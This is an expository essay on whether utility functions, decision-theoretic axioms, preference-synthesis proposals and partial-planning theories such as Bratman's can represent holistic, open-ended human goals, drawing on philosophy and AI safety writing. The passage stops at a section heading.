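# Whether formal models of agency can capture the holistic, unstructured goals of humans

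## What it would mean for a formal model to capture a human goal

A formal model of agency describes mathematically what an agent wants, what it can do, and how the two are related. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all use such models, and in many of them the agent tries to make some number as large as possible. People seldom experience their own goals this way. Someone who wants to raise a child well or make a beautiful garden starts with a rough picture and works out much of the content along the way. Whether formal models can capture such goals depends on what the models contain, what is distinctive about the goals, and what "capture" means.

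Even an errand shows part of the difficulty. Charlie Steiner's post *Hierarchical planning* describes a shopper who decides to bike to the supermarket down the street, get some vegetables and tofu, and come home. He doesn't plan beforehand what to do if the peanut butter is on the second shelf instead of the third, or how hard each muscle will have to pull. He works out the details when he needs them. To get going, he thinks of his shoes, coat and bike, and then breaks down putting on the shoes into smaller movements.

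The errand leaves open only how the shopper gets food, and he can tell whether he succeeded by looking in the bag. The goal of doing good is less clear. Steiner writes that people pursue it with "a vague notion of what it would look and feel like" and break it down into more concrete tasks. Someone who sets out to do good may end up teaching adults to read or looking after the old, and the original aim doesn't determine which. She may also change her mind along the way about what would count as success.

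### The standard vocabulary

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If the shopper prefers tofu to beans and beans to an empty cupboard, the function could assign them 2, 1 and 0. It could also assign them 100, 7 and 3, because so far only the order of the numbers matters.

To measure how much better one outcome is than another, decision theorists bring in chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offer her a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as the prizes, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The method assumes that she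 values a lottery at its *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Each O is a possible outcome of the option L, and each p is the probability of that outcome. For the traveller's lottery, the sum is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff describe the same traveller equally well.

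An outcome can be a momentary state of the world or a *history*, the whole course of events over time. If one person buys his food and another steals the same food from a neighbour, their kitchens may look identical that evening, but the histories differ, and most people care about the difference. Steiner adds that people can hardly have a utility function over momentary states of the universe, since nobody wants the universe frozen forever in its best state.

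A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation. Steiner's shopper acts without a complete policy, which would cover every possible case, such as reaching up if the peanut butter is on the third shelf, bending if it is on the second, and buying almond butter if the shop has run out.

A *Markov decision process* puts several of these pieces together. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward for each step. In a toy version of the errand, the shopper starts at home. The ride to the shop costs him 1 and succeeds nine times in ten; otherwise a flat tyre leaves him where he began. The ride back with food, which never fails, earns 9. A smooth trip therefore scores 8, a trip with one flat tyre scores 7, and the policy of trying until it works scores about 7.9 on average. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024),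 in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the general form, in which the utility of a whole sequence of states s and actions a is the sum of the rewards for its steps:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

The Markov assumption is that the probabilities and the reward depend only on the current step, not on what happened earlier, which makes it awkward to reward things like keeping a promise.

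### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

So far we have only assumed that the traveller values lotteries at their expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that this follows from four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences.

Under *completeness*, the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Under *transitivity*, if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it also likes C at least as much as A. *Continuity* guarantees that the Bangkok lottery exists. If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B, so even a terrible outcome can be worth risking if its probability is small enough. Under *independence*, the agent can disregard whatever two lotteries have in common when comparing them.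 If B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B as one prize in a lottery never makes the lottery worse, whatever the other prize is.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility under some utility function. Such preferences are called *coherent*. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem covers options whose probabilities are given, as in a casino. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a companion theorem for people who have to supply the probabilities themselves, such as a mountaineer judging the weather.

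The proof starts with preferences that satisfy the axioms and derives numbers that represent them. It leaves open whether real people satisfy the axioms or have any reason to. A person with coherent preferences evaluates her options "as if she were aiming to maximize expected utility", in the words of the entry *Decision Theory* on Encyclopedia.com, but she need not calculate expected utility before acting.

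Whether completeness holds depends on what one takes a preference to be. Many economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose. Completeness is then almost guaranteed, because a person who faces two options must end up doing something. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may lack that judgement. The entry gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. It is doubtful that everyone must have a view on that, and people who want to do good face comparisons of this kind.

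### Holistic goals and unstructured goals

A goal is *holistic* when its achievement depends on how the parts fit together, so that the value of the whole is not the sum of the values of its parts. Such a goal is not separable, since separability requires each part to contribute the same value whatever the other parts are. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) introduces the idea with a human life, whose value, on the simplest view, is the total of the values of its days. The philosopher G. E. Moore warned in 1903 against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts.

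For example, suppose the shopper is buying for a dinner and must choose fish or beef, and white wine or red. He rates fish with white wine at 10, beef with red wine at 10, and either mismatch at 4. If each rating were the sum of separate values for the two items, the two good dinners would have the same total as the two mismatches, because both pairs of dinners contain one fish, one beef, one white wine and one red. But the totals are 20 and 8, so no set of values for the single items can add up to his ratings.

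Philosophers disagree about whether the extra value belongs to the whole or to its parts. *Two kinds of holism about values* contrasts Moore's view with Jonathan Dancy's and favours Moore's. Moore denies that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, so the white wine is worth what it always was and pairing it with the fish adds something more. Dancy denies that a part keeps the same value in every setting, so the wine itself is worth more beside the fish. If Dancy is right, considering a thing in isolation is no longer a reliable test of its value, as Schroeder (2025) points out in *Supplement to Value Theory*. A modeller who asked the shopper to rate each bottle separately would learn little about how he values the dinner.

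*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* is among the works that question Moore's principle. And one can always keep the sum by redefining the parts, so that "white wine with fish" counts as a single item. But the list of parts then grows until it is nearly a list of wholes, and adding up the parts no longer helps explain the value of a whole.

Holism of this kind is compatible with the four axioms. A utility function can assign any number to the fish dinner with white wine, so long as the outcome is the dinner as a whole. The independence axiom concerns alternatives of which only one will happen. It requires that the value of tonight's fish not depend on the beef that a coin toss might have brought instead. Holism does rule out building the utility from separate scores for items or moments when each score ignores the rest.

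An *unstructured* goal has no fixed list of features, weights or subgoals. The dinner goal is holistic but structured, since two features and four ratings describe it completely. A goal can also be unstructured without being holistic, such as a woman's goal of doing small kindnesses for her neighbours. Each kindness may add its own bit of good regardless of the others, so the total is a plain sum, but she could not list in advance what will count as a kindness or how much a visit counts relative to lending a ladder. Raising a child well is plausibly both holistic and unstructured. Strictness that helps in a warm household may do harm in a cold one, and parents find out what matters partly by seeing who the child becomes.

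Modelling a holistic goal requires a more complicated function, but nobody yet knows what inputs the function should take for an unstructured goal.

### Representing, explaining and guiding

A model can *represent* a goal by reproducing the person's choices, *explain* it by describing the process behind those choices, or *guide* the person by giving a standard they would accept. Writers on decision theory more often distinguish only between how people decide and how they should decide, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* does. Representing and explaining need to be separated because very different processes can lead to the same choices.

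Suppose the shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else represents the trip without error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this "degenerate" function to show how little it proves that a function fits someone's behavior. The function does not reflect how he decided what to buy, and it will not help him choose next week if the shop is out of apples.

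Steiner's description of the trip captures the process better, from large steps like deciding to ride to small ones like putting on shoes. But someone who knew only this could not predict whether the shopper would buy apples or pears, so the description explains something about the trip while representing the choices poorly.

The goal a person would accept as a guide can differ from the one that best predicts or explains his behavior. If a shopper buys chocolate whenever he shops hungry, a model that includes his hunger may predict the chocolate and correctly explain it, yet he may still refuse to accept it as a statement of his goal. He would accept "food for a week of decent dinners" as his standard, even though it never predicts the chocolate.

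The form of a goal matters more to some of these jobs than to others. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) separates a goal's form from its meaning, which in its main example is an ordering of policies. On this account, wanting to eat out less and wanting to cook at home more have similar meanings. The second may be the better starting point for planning, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the places to avoid. Either form would do for representing the person's behaviour, but an explanation needs the one she has in mind.

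Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that explanation also matters for guidance. A preference in the decision theorist's sense is "thin", a judgement that one option is better, without the reasons behind it. They think that a modeller who lacks those reasons is unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse. That seems right for the shopper. Knowing that he chose tofu over beef is little help in choosing for him from a menu he has never seen, whereas knowing that he doesn't eat animals settles much of the choice.

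### Five views of human goals

Defenders of utility functions hold that any goal, however vague it feels, can be expressed as a utility function if the outcomes include everything the person cares about. Planning theorists hold that people commit to partial plans, act on them, and fill in the missing steps and means later. Steiner develops this idea with context agents, whose goals lie partly in how a task is broken down. A third view is that people want patterns that exist only across a stretch of time, such as a promise made and kept. Other writers describe human preferences as incomplete, conflicting and dependent on context. Some philosophers hold that people pursue ideals and take part in practices, such as a friendship or a craft, that no ranking of outcomes describes.

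## The view that any goal can be written as a utility function

The claim that a utility function can express any goal is weaker than it sounds, since it requires only that some assignment of numbers rank a person's options as she does. Such an assignment exists only if her preferences are consistent and the outcomes are described in enough detail. A defender of the view therefore has to give a reason for preferences to be consistent and some evidence that descriptions of outcomes can include everything people care about.

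### Paying to go in a circle

Incoherent preferences can cost a person money, which is one reason to avoid them. Suppose a woman has a ticket to a concert. She would rather see a play than the concert, a film than the play, and the concert than the film, and she would pay up to £6 for each swap. A dealer trades her a play ticket for her concert ticket and £5, then a film ticket for the play ticket and £5, then the concert ticket for the film ticket and £5. She now has her original ticket and £15 less, although she preferred each swap to refusing it. After twenty rounds she has lost £300. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

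No utility function yields these preferences. If u gives the value of each ticket in pounds, her willingness to make the three swaps requires:

u(play) − u(concert) > 5
u(film) − u(play) > 5
u(concert) − u(film) > 5

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 15, so 0 would have to be greater than 15.

She might foresee the third swap and turn down the first. But then she is refusing a play she says she prefers to the concert, because accepting it would lead to the third swap, given her other two preferences. She has started to treat the combination of her preferences as a problem, which is most of what the defender wanted her to accept.

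The money-pump argument supports only some of the axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It counts against cyclic preferences and so supports transitivity. Independence needs separate arguments, and philosophers dispute whether any money pump works against someone who has no view on how two options compare.

The money-pump argument also works only if the victim ends up, in her own view, back where she started. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines an airline that claims to have money-pumped a customer because she paid to fly to Paris and then paid again to fly back. The customer has less money but isn't worried, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home.

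### Putting the past into the outcome

When outcomes are whole histories, a utility function can take account of the trip to Paris and much else that a snapshot leaves out. Suppose a woman can spend Saturday helping a friend move house or working in her garden. If she promised to help, she rates helping at 10 and gardening at 0. If she made no promise, she rates helping at 6 and gardening at 7. A utility function over histories can assign gardening a different value in each case because the promise is part of the history.

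Fairness seems harder to capture with a utility function. A father has one spare ticket and two children, Ann and Ben, and he would rather toss a coin than hand the ticket to either of them. If the only outcomes are "Ann goes" and "Ben goes", this preference conflicts with expected utility, because the value of the toss is an average of the two and an average can't be higher than both. But the father probably sees the way the child is chosen as part of the outcome. Suppose "Ann goes after a fair toss" is worth 10 and "Ann goes because her father picked her" is worth 7, and likewise for Ben. Then the toss is worth more than picking either child, and he can prefer it without violating any axiom.

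An outcome can also include the order of events in a life. Two people may have the same good and bad years in opposite orders, one rising from poverty to success and the other falling from success to poverty. Someone who thinks the first life went better can assign it a higher utility.

A defender can also treat much vagueness as uncertainty. A gardener may not know which garden she would find beautiful, but she can still think that a course on planting design will probably bring her closer to it.

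### Valuing events instead of worlds

A complete history of the universe is too much for the gardener to think about, so the view would be implausible if it required her to value one. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, tries to keep coherence without that requirement. He rejects what he calls reductive utility. Under this account, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and utility is a function that assigns each world a number, which a computer could in principle calculate to any accuracy. If worlds consist of quarks and the gardener cares about beauty, her utility function has to include a detector that finds beauty among quarks. She also couldn't know every fact about the world and still be unsure how good it was.

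Demski's alternative draws on work by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent gives probabilities and values directly to events, which are things it can think of as happening or not happening, such as "the cherry tree thrives". Coherence is then a relation between the values of different events. If A and B can't both happen, then:

U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

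Suppose the gardener thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she plants a cherry tree and it thrives, which she values at 8, and a 0.1 chance that she plants it and it dies, which she values at 0. Planting the tree is then worth (0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.4 = 6. Later she realises that a thriving tree might shade the vegetables. She splits the first event into a shady version, with probability 0.1 and value 5, and a harmless one, with probability 0.2 and value 9.5. Weighted by probability, these average to 8, which matches her original valuation. If they didn't, she would have to change one of her valuations. She can keep splitting events as long as she likes without ever having to describe a complete world.

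This suits people with unfinished goals much better than a function over worlds does. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans even approximately have a utility function, and easier to believe that "humans have expectations on propositions".

He also thinks that the reductive view excludes some reasonable preferences. In his example, an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day it likes and −10 if it never presses the button. To calculate the utility of a history, a computer could look through the days until it found the one with the press. If there is no press, it would search forever, so the function is not computable. An agent that values events needs only a probability that the press will come. Say it starts with a 1/2 chance of never pressing, a 1/4 chance of pressing on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one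 day without a press, and −6 after two. Each update takes a line of arithmetic. (As Demski notes, such an agent would press the button immediately.)

A reviewer of Demski's post accepts the worry about quarks but thinks the proposal only hints at a solution, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms its events or how experience changes their values. The reviewer also questions the button example, because if the day of the press depends on when a randomly chosen computer program halts, the probability that the button is ever pressed is uncomputable. Both objections seem right to me, but the second matters little for gardeners. The first matters more, because the rule for events can be used to find that two of the gardener's valuations disagree, but not to produce the valuations.

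### Building one function from many partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a way to turn people's actual preferences into a single utility function. He starts with *partial preferences*, in which a person compares situations along one dimension and imagines everything else staying the same, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor." According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the procedure sorts these preferences into levels and combines them from the top down into a utility function over world-histories.

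A person has only a few of her partial preferences in mind at any moment, so Armstrong would elicit more by asking short hypothetical questions, simple enough not to create new preferences. He would then group similar preferences and extend each group to situations the person never considered. A fear of one dark alley might become an aversion to violence and theft in general. Each extended preference gets a weight, and the utility of a history is the weighted sum. Armstrong expects most conflicts between preferences to end in compromise at this step. In his example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

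People also have preferences about their preferences, and these change the weights. Suppose a man gives comfort a weight of 3 and generosity a weight of 2. He must choose between a quiet evening at home, which satisfies only comfort, and helping a neighbour, which satisfies only generosity. Staying home wins by 3 to 2. But he also wishes he were more generous. If that wish raises the weight of generosity to 4, helping wins by 4 to 3.

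Armstrong has practical reasons for turning this material into a utility function, even though it looks nothing like one. He thinks that utility functions are more stable than other kinds of preference in an agent that can modify itself, and easier to transfer from one agent to another, which matters if the aim is to give an AI a human's goals. He says explicitly that he is constructing the function, not discovering one that already existed. Different reasonable choices of weights would lead to different functions, and he hopes that all of them would avoid disaster.

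The extension step is the weakest part. Someone who values happy experiences can recognise them in her friends and perhaps in her dog. To extend this to a ranking of all possible worlds, a modeller would need a way to tell which physical systems have such experiences, and nobody has one. Armstrong himself notes that a person who hears "this is what you really prefer" might answer "no!" just because somebody else worked it out for her. He suggests involving her in the construction, which might help, but her goal would then depend partly on how the construction went.

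### A utility function for any behaviour

The view is flexible because an outcome can include anything, but this also makes it uninformative to find a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, since one always exists. For any agent with policy π, we can assign a history a utility of 1 if every action the agent takes in it is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Following π guarantees a utility of 1, which is the maximum, so the agent maximises expected utility whatever its policy is.

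A utility function can also describe the woman with the theatre tickets, who trades concert for play, play for film and film for concert, and loses £15 on the way. If the function gives that history a utility of 1, then by that measure she got exactly what she wanted. The function that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote for the ten apples and two oranges did the same for a single shopping trip, but this one also covers everything the agent would have done in other circumstances.

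Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, used the construction against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system must pursue goals because it must be coherent. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not imply goal-directed behaviour. Shah leaves "goal-directed" as an intuitive notion. His examples of agents that are not goal-directed include a robot that twitches at random and one that always takes the option labelled "A". *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, also argues that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates the resulting history above all others.

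One could block the construction by allowing only utilities over momentary states. Utility then couldn't depend on whether the agent had twitched correctly in the past, unless the current state included a record of it. But this restriction would also exclude the goals in the examples of the promise, the coin toss and the life that got better, which depend on history too. Defenders accommodate those goals by allowing utilities over whole histories, and this also lets the twitching robot count as a utility maximizer. Grace describes the robot, not entirely seriously, as "a creature of more refined tastes", one that cares about whole histories rather than the sum of separate successes, as people with holistic goals also do.

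### Whether coherence pushes towards goals

Grace accepts the construction but thinks people conclude too much from it. Shah's argument concerns what coherence logically implies, but even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could still make some kinds much more likely than others. Finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour also doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has.

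She asks the reader to picture two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple are enjoying sitting in the car. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look alike from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement eventually and drive off, while the first stay where they are.

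In her other example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership without morning classes, so the program is spending an extra dollar for nothing. Perhaps it was built to favour exactly this series of purchases. But if it has preferences for good memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently at each offer, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

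Grace guesses that an agent which reforms itself for this reason will end up much as it was, only less conflicted. If it used to accept anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire an unrelated goal. It will also waste less effort working against itself, so it will pursue its existing goals more forcefully. She thinks very few agents would reform themselves into twitchers.

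Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, objected that this relies on a notion of inner preference that nobody has defined. In a footnote, Grace suggests that an inner feature counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again ties preferences to behaviour. The objection is weaker when the agent is a person, because people can say that they feel torn, and often between what, which gives evidence about their preferences beyond their choices.

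The strength of this push toward coherence is unclear. Grace points out that humans are still incoherent about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate independence, despite having had hundreds of thousands of years to improve. There are also easier ways to stop losing money than becoming coherent. The woman with the tickets could refuse to deal with that man again and keep her three preferences.

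Grace and Shah disagree less than their titles suggest. Shah agrees that an agent with weak or conflicting goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently, but he denies that intelligence alone gives an agent goals. Since people already have goals, Grace's argument is more relevant here. It seems right, but it starts with whatever the person already cares about. It gives a parent a reason to stop undoing on Tuesday what she did on Monday, but it doesn't help her work out what a good upbringing is.

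How much an agent's preferences conflict depends on what the agent cares about. Grace concedes that an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days faces no inner pressure to change, if the day really matters to it. So no one can call an agent's preferences incoherent without knowing which differences matter to it.

### When staying home is two outcomes

The philosopher John Broome examined this problem through a man called Maurice, who is offered two options at a time. Maurice chooses Rome over a mountaineering trip because mountains frighten him. He chooses staying home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying home, because staying home would then be cowardly. His preferences therefore form a cycle.

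Yet Maurice doesn't seem confused. He can say that staying home after turning down Rome (Hr) and staying home after turning down the mountains (Hm) are different outcomes, since only the second is cowardly. He then ranks them Hr, Rome, mountaineering, Hm, with no cycle. A dealer would also find it harder to pump him for money than it was with the theatre tickets. Maurice might pay to give up Rome and stay home, but once the dealer offers the mountains, staying home would be Hm instead of the Hr he paid for. If he foresees that offer, he needn't pay.

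The economist Amartya Sen discussed a similar case with fruit. A guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one. A proper description of her choices has to mention manners.

But anybody can do this. The woman with the tickets could say that choosing a concert over a film is a different outcome from choosing a concert over a play. If every such difference creates a new outcome, nobody's preferences ever form a cycle, and transitivity rules nothing out. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

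The limit applies to Maurice's comparison of Hr and Hm. Nobody can offer him a choice between them, since each includes the offer he turned down. But he has to prefer Hr, because his new ranking puts it above Hm. That preference is reasonable if turning down the mountains really is cowardly and cowardice is worth avoiding. If there is nothing wrong with staying at home whatever the alternative was, Maurice ought to be indifferent between Hr and Hm. They then count as one outcome, and his preferences are cyclic again.

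Fairness and promises pass this test easily. The ticket buyer fails it unless she can explain why the unchosen film should matter to her evening at the concert. The twitching robot also fails, because its utility function treats histories as different merely because they contain different twitches. Broome's rule thus restores the axioms' content. But the axioms don't determine whether cowardice is a good reason to prefer one evening at home to another, so someone has to decide that before applying them. A modeller who wanted only to describe Maurice could use his own reasons, however silly, to decide which outcomes differ, but would then have to learn those reasons from him.

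### Questions with barren answers

In *Hierarchical planning*, Steiner emphatically denies that humans have utility functions. But his main objection is that the framework leads people to ask interesting questions about human values that turn out to have "dismal and barren answers".

One such question is what a human utility function would be defined over. It would have to be universe-histories, because states of the universe are not enough, and there are so many possible functions over histories that it is hard to say anything interesting about them. The triviality construction supports his point, since one of those functions fits the twitching robot.

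Another question is what utility function an idealised person would have, if she knew more, was more moral and had thought for longer. Steiner accepts that many functions over histories would be wonderful to put into practice, and that such a person might have some of them. But describing the function leaves out how she got from her present values to the better ones. He says "the actual idealization process, the interesting bit," happens in some other language.

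Armstrong tries to spell out such a process, so his proposal is a good test of the complaint. Nearly all of it concerns mental models, hypothetical questions, and wishes to be a different sort of person. The utility function appears at the end, as the format of the answer. Broome's rule is similar, since the hard thinking about cowardice and manners comes before the ranking.

A defender could reply that the format in which a goal is written matters. Once the man with the generous streak has his weights, he can compare evenings he has never considered, including risky ones, and notice when two of his plans conflict. Demski's rule for events allows some of this while the plans are still rough. Steiner's complaint doesn't apply to these uses, though it does suggest looking elsewhere to explain how the man got his weights.

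Capturing a goal can mean representing it, explaining the person's choices, or guiding them, and the view is therefore most secure on representation. A utility function can reproduce any pattern of choices, but this is trivial unless the outcomes are ones the person herself would distinguish. The function explains her choices only if something in her works roughly like the model. Demski suspects that expectations about events do, and Grace thinks inner preferences might. As a guide, the function is useful for someone who knows roughly how much she values each thing but keeps undermining her own goals. The woman who wants to do good, and can't yet say how teaching an adult to read compares with looking after the old, would have to make that comparison before she could use the function as a guide.

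## The view that people act on partial plans and fill in the details later

The woman who wants to do good can decide to teach without first comparing teaching with looking after the old. She can sign up with a reading programme for the autumn and leave open whom she will teach and how. The philosopher Michael Bratman has built a theory of human agency around decisions like hers.

### Intentions as commitments

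Philosophers have often tried to explain intention in terms of desire and belief. On that approach, a man who raises his arm to hail a cab wants a cab and believes that raising his arm will get him one, and his intention is just the way this desire and belief relate to the movement. Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, starts instead from intentions about the future, such as his own to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, and asks what role they play in a person's life.

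Intentions have effects that even strong desires don't. Someone can badly want to fly home on Sunday and just as badly want to stay another week. Once he intends to fly, he has settled the matter. He stops weighing the two options, begins to think about getting to the airport, and will normally leave when the time comes.

Bratman thinks intentions can only work like this if they meet three demands. A person's plans should be consistent, so that she could carry them all out together if her beliefs were true. They should be means-end coherent, so she should fill in the necessary steps in time to take them. And they should be stable, because a plan she reconsidered every hour would save her no thought and nobody could rely on it.

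His trip home shows how the demands work together. Because he intends to fly, he has to work out how to reach the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without considering how comfortable it is. He then chooses between a cab and a bus by weighing speed and convenience against cost. Decision theory describes this kind of comparison, but his plan has already determined which options he compares.

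### A day with gaps in it

Plans can be incomplete in two ways, which *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) illustrates with one woman's day. She plans to give a lecture in the morning, pick up a book at the bookstore on the way back, attend a meeting, and later collect her child from school, but she hasn't decided what to do between the meeting and the school run. Her plan is *temporally partial* because it covers only some hours of the day.

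It is also *structurally partial*, because she has decided on some ends but not the means. She will buy the book, but she hasn't chosen a route to the shop or a credit card to pay with. This sort of gap matters more for unfinished goals, since a parent who has resolved to raise a bilingual child has the same kind of plan on a much larger scale.

Leaving the means open also keeps more of her other options open. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't also plan to pay for the book in cash, but she can still plan just to buy it, because she could use a card.

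### From an option to an intention

Israel and Pollack worked on artificial intelligence, and the three authors wanted both to describe people and to produce a design that an artificial agent could use. The design stores the agent's beliefs, desires, adopted plans, and a library of recipes for getting things done. Several processes work on these stores.

Suppose the woman has decided to read a certain book today. The *means-end reasoner* generates ways to fill the gaps in her adopted plans, such as borrowing the book from the library or buying it. It can do this at any time, but must do so before a gap puts a plan at risk.

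Other options come from changes in the world. The *opportunity analyser* proposes these when the agent notices a change, welcome or not. For example, an old colleague turns up at the lecture and is free for lunch, or the school rings because the agent's child is ill.

Every proposal then goes through the *compatibility filter*, which checks it against her existing plans. If the library is open only during her lecture, the filter removes the proposal to go there. Lunch with the colleague passes. The check has to take much less effort than careful thought, or she would gain nothing by making it. It might look only at whether two activities overlap in time and place, and it may sometimes let through proposals that clash with her plans or block proposals that don't.

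Collecting the sick child clashes with the meeting, so the filter would remove that option too. But a *filter override mechanism* runs alongside the filter and picks out clashing options that are important enough to consider anyway. She then reconsiders whether to attend the meeting, and may still decide to go.

The last step is *deliberation*. The agent weighs the remaining options against one another based on her beliefs and desires. The option she chooses becomes a new intention, which she adds to her plans and which then constrains what she considers next.

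The override is the hardest part to get right. Bratman and colleagues describe a robot, Rosie, that arrives to replace the tube in a dead computer screen. If Rosie finds that somebody has turned the contrast down, reconsidering is worthwhile, since turning it up is far cheaper than replacing the tube. If it finds that the old tube could be repaired, it may spend so long comparing repair with replacement that the small saving isn't worth the delay. In another case, Rosie ignores a spare tube on the site that is slightly better than the one it brought. Whether this was a mistake depends on what else it could have done with the time it would have spent reconsidering.

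No override could trigger only the deliberations that would lead to a worthwhile change of plan. That would require predicting how each deliberation would end, and Rosie could then change the plan without deliberating. A designer can only choose which errors to risk. Rosie should reconsider often if tubes are very expensive, but carry on with its plan if one tube is much like another.

### Leaving the details until later

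People can't work out the best course of action afresh at every moment, as an agent with unlimited computing power could, because thinking takes time and the world changes in the meantime. A traveller who compares every route to the station may miss the train. Bratman and colleagues point out that many planning programs of their day avoided this problem by assuming that nothing would change between the start of planning and the first action.

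People also lack the knowledge to plan far ahead in detail. Much of a detailed plan for the distant future will rest on false guesses, so making one is mostly wasted effort. Parents of a newborn can't sensibly choose between the violin and football for her tenth year, because the choice depends largely on what she turns out to be like.

Earlier programs also used plans with gaps. NOAH, a planner from the 1970s, began with an abstract plan and refined it into a complete one. Bratman and colleagues instead propose that the agent act while the gaps remain. The woman in their example could decide at breakfast whether to pay by credit card, as part of a full schedule, or wait until she is at the till and knows how much cash she has left after lunch. Both methods might lead to the same actions on a day without surprises, but when something unexpected happens, waiting lets her decide with more information.

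### A robot that plans "in the now"

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2011), in *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now*, built a system that acts on partial plans and tested it on simulated household jobs. In their main example, a robot has to wash an object, A, and put it in a storage room. Its first plan has two steps, "wash A" and "put A in storage". The robot commits to this plan and works on the washing without planning the storage in more detail.

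To wash A, the robot must pick it up and put it in the washer, but objects B and C block the way. It decides to move B first, finds that C is in the way of B, and moves C, then B. Then it carries A to the washer and runs it. It plans the second step, putting A in storage, only after the wash, starting from wherever A lies in the washer. It picks A up, discovers that D blocks the path to storage, puts A down again, moves D, and then stores A. The whole task takes 13 actions and 14 separate plans, none longer than four steps.

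Short plans take much less work to find because the search generally grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With ten possible actions at each step, a planner might have to look through 10¹² sequences to find a twelve-step plan, but only 3 × 10⁴ to find three four-step plans. In the largest test, which was to clean and tidy a six-room house, the system took 65 steps and never made a plan longer than seven steps.

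The saving depends on an assumption that Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez call serialisability: no matter how the robot carries out the first abstract step, it must still have some way to carry out the later steps without undoing the first. They try to choose abstract steps for which this is true, and they add the requirements of later steps to earlier ones. For instance, the robot has to keep A clean while it clears D out of the way.

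Swapping two blocks, for example, breaks the assumption. Neither block can move into its new place while the other is still there, so the robot can't finish moving one before it starts on the other. It has to put one block somewhere else temporarily. The system found a solution, but it needed 22 plans for only 8 actions, and the hierarchy gave little help. Later robot planners also have to go back and try again when a plan can't be completed, according to an overview on Robohub.

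Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez prove that their method will reach any reachable goal if the robot's description of its actions is correct and the robot can always return to an earlier state. The proof covers a finite set of options, so it doesn't extend to the working program, which considers only a few of the infinitely many places where it could put things. A household robot can usually move a chair back, but a parent can't return a child to the age of four and try a different school, so a badly chosen early step may do permanent harm.

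The assumption is especially hard to maintain for holistic goals. A shopper who wants fish with white wine or beef with red can't choose the wine and the main course independently. If he buys white wine first and the shop has no fish, he has to return the wine. He could avoid this by including "food and wine that go together" in his abstract plan, but only because he already knows how they depend on each other. A gardener who doesn't yet know which plants will suit the wall can't account for that requirement when she builds it.

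### Comparing plans by expected value

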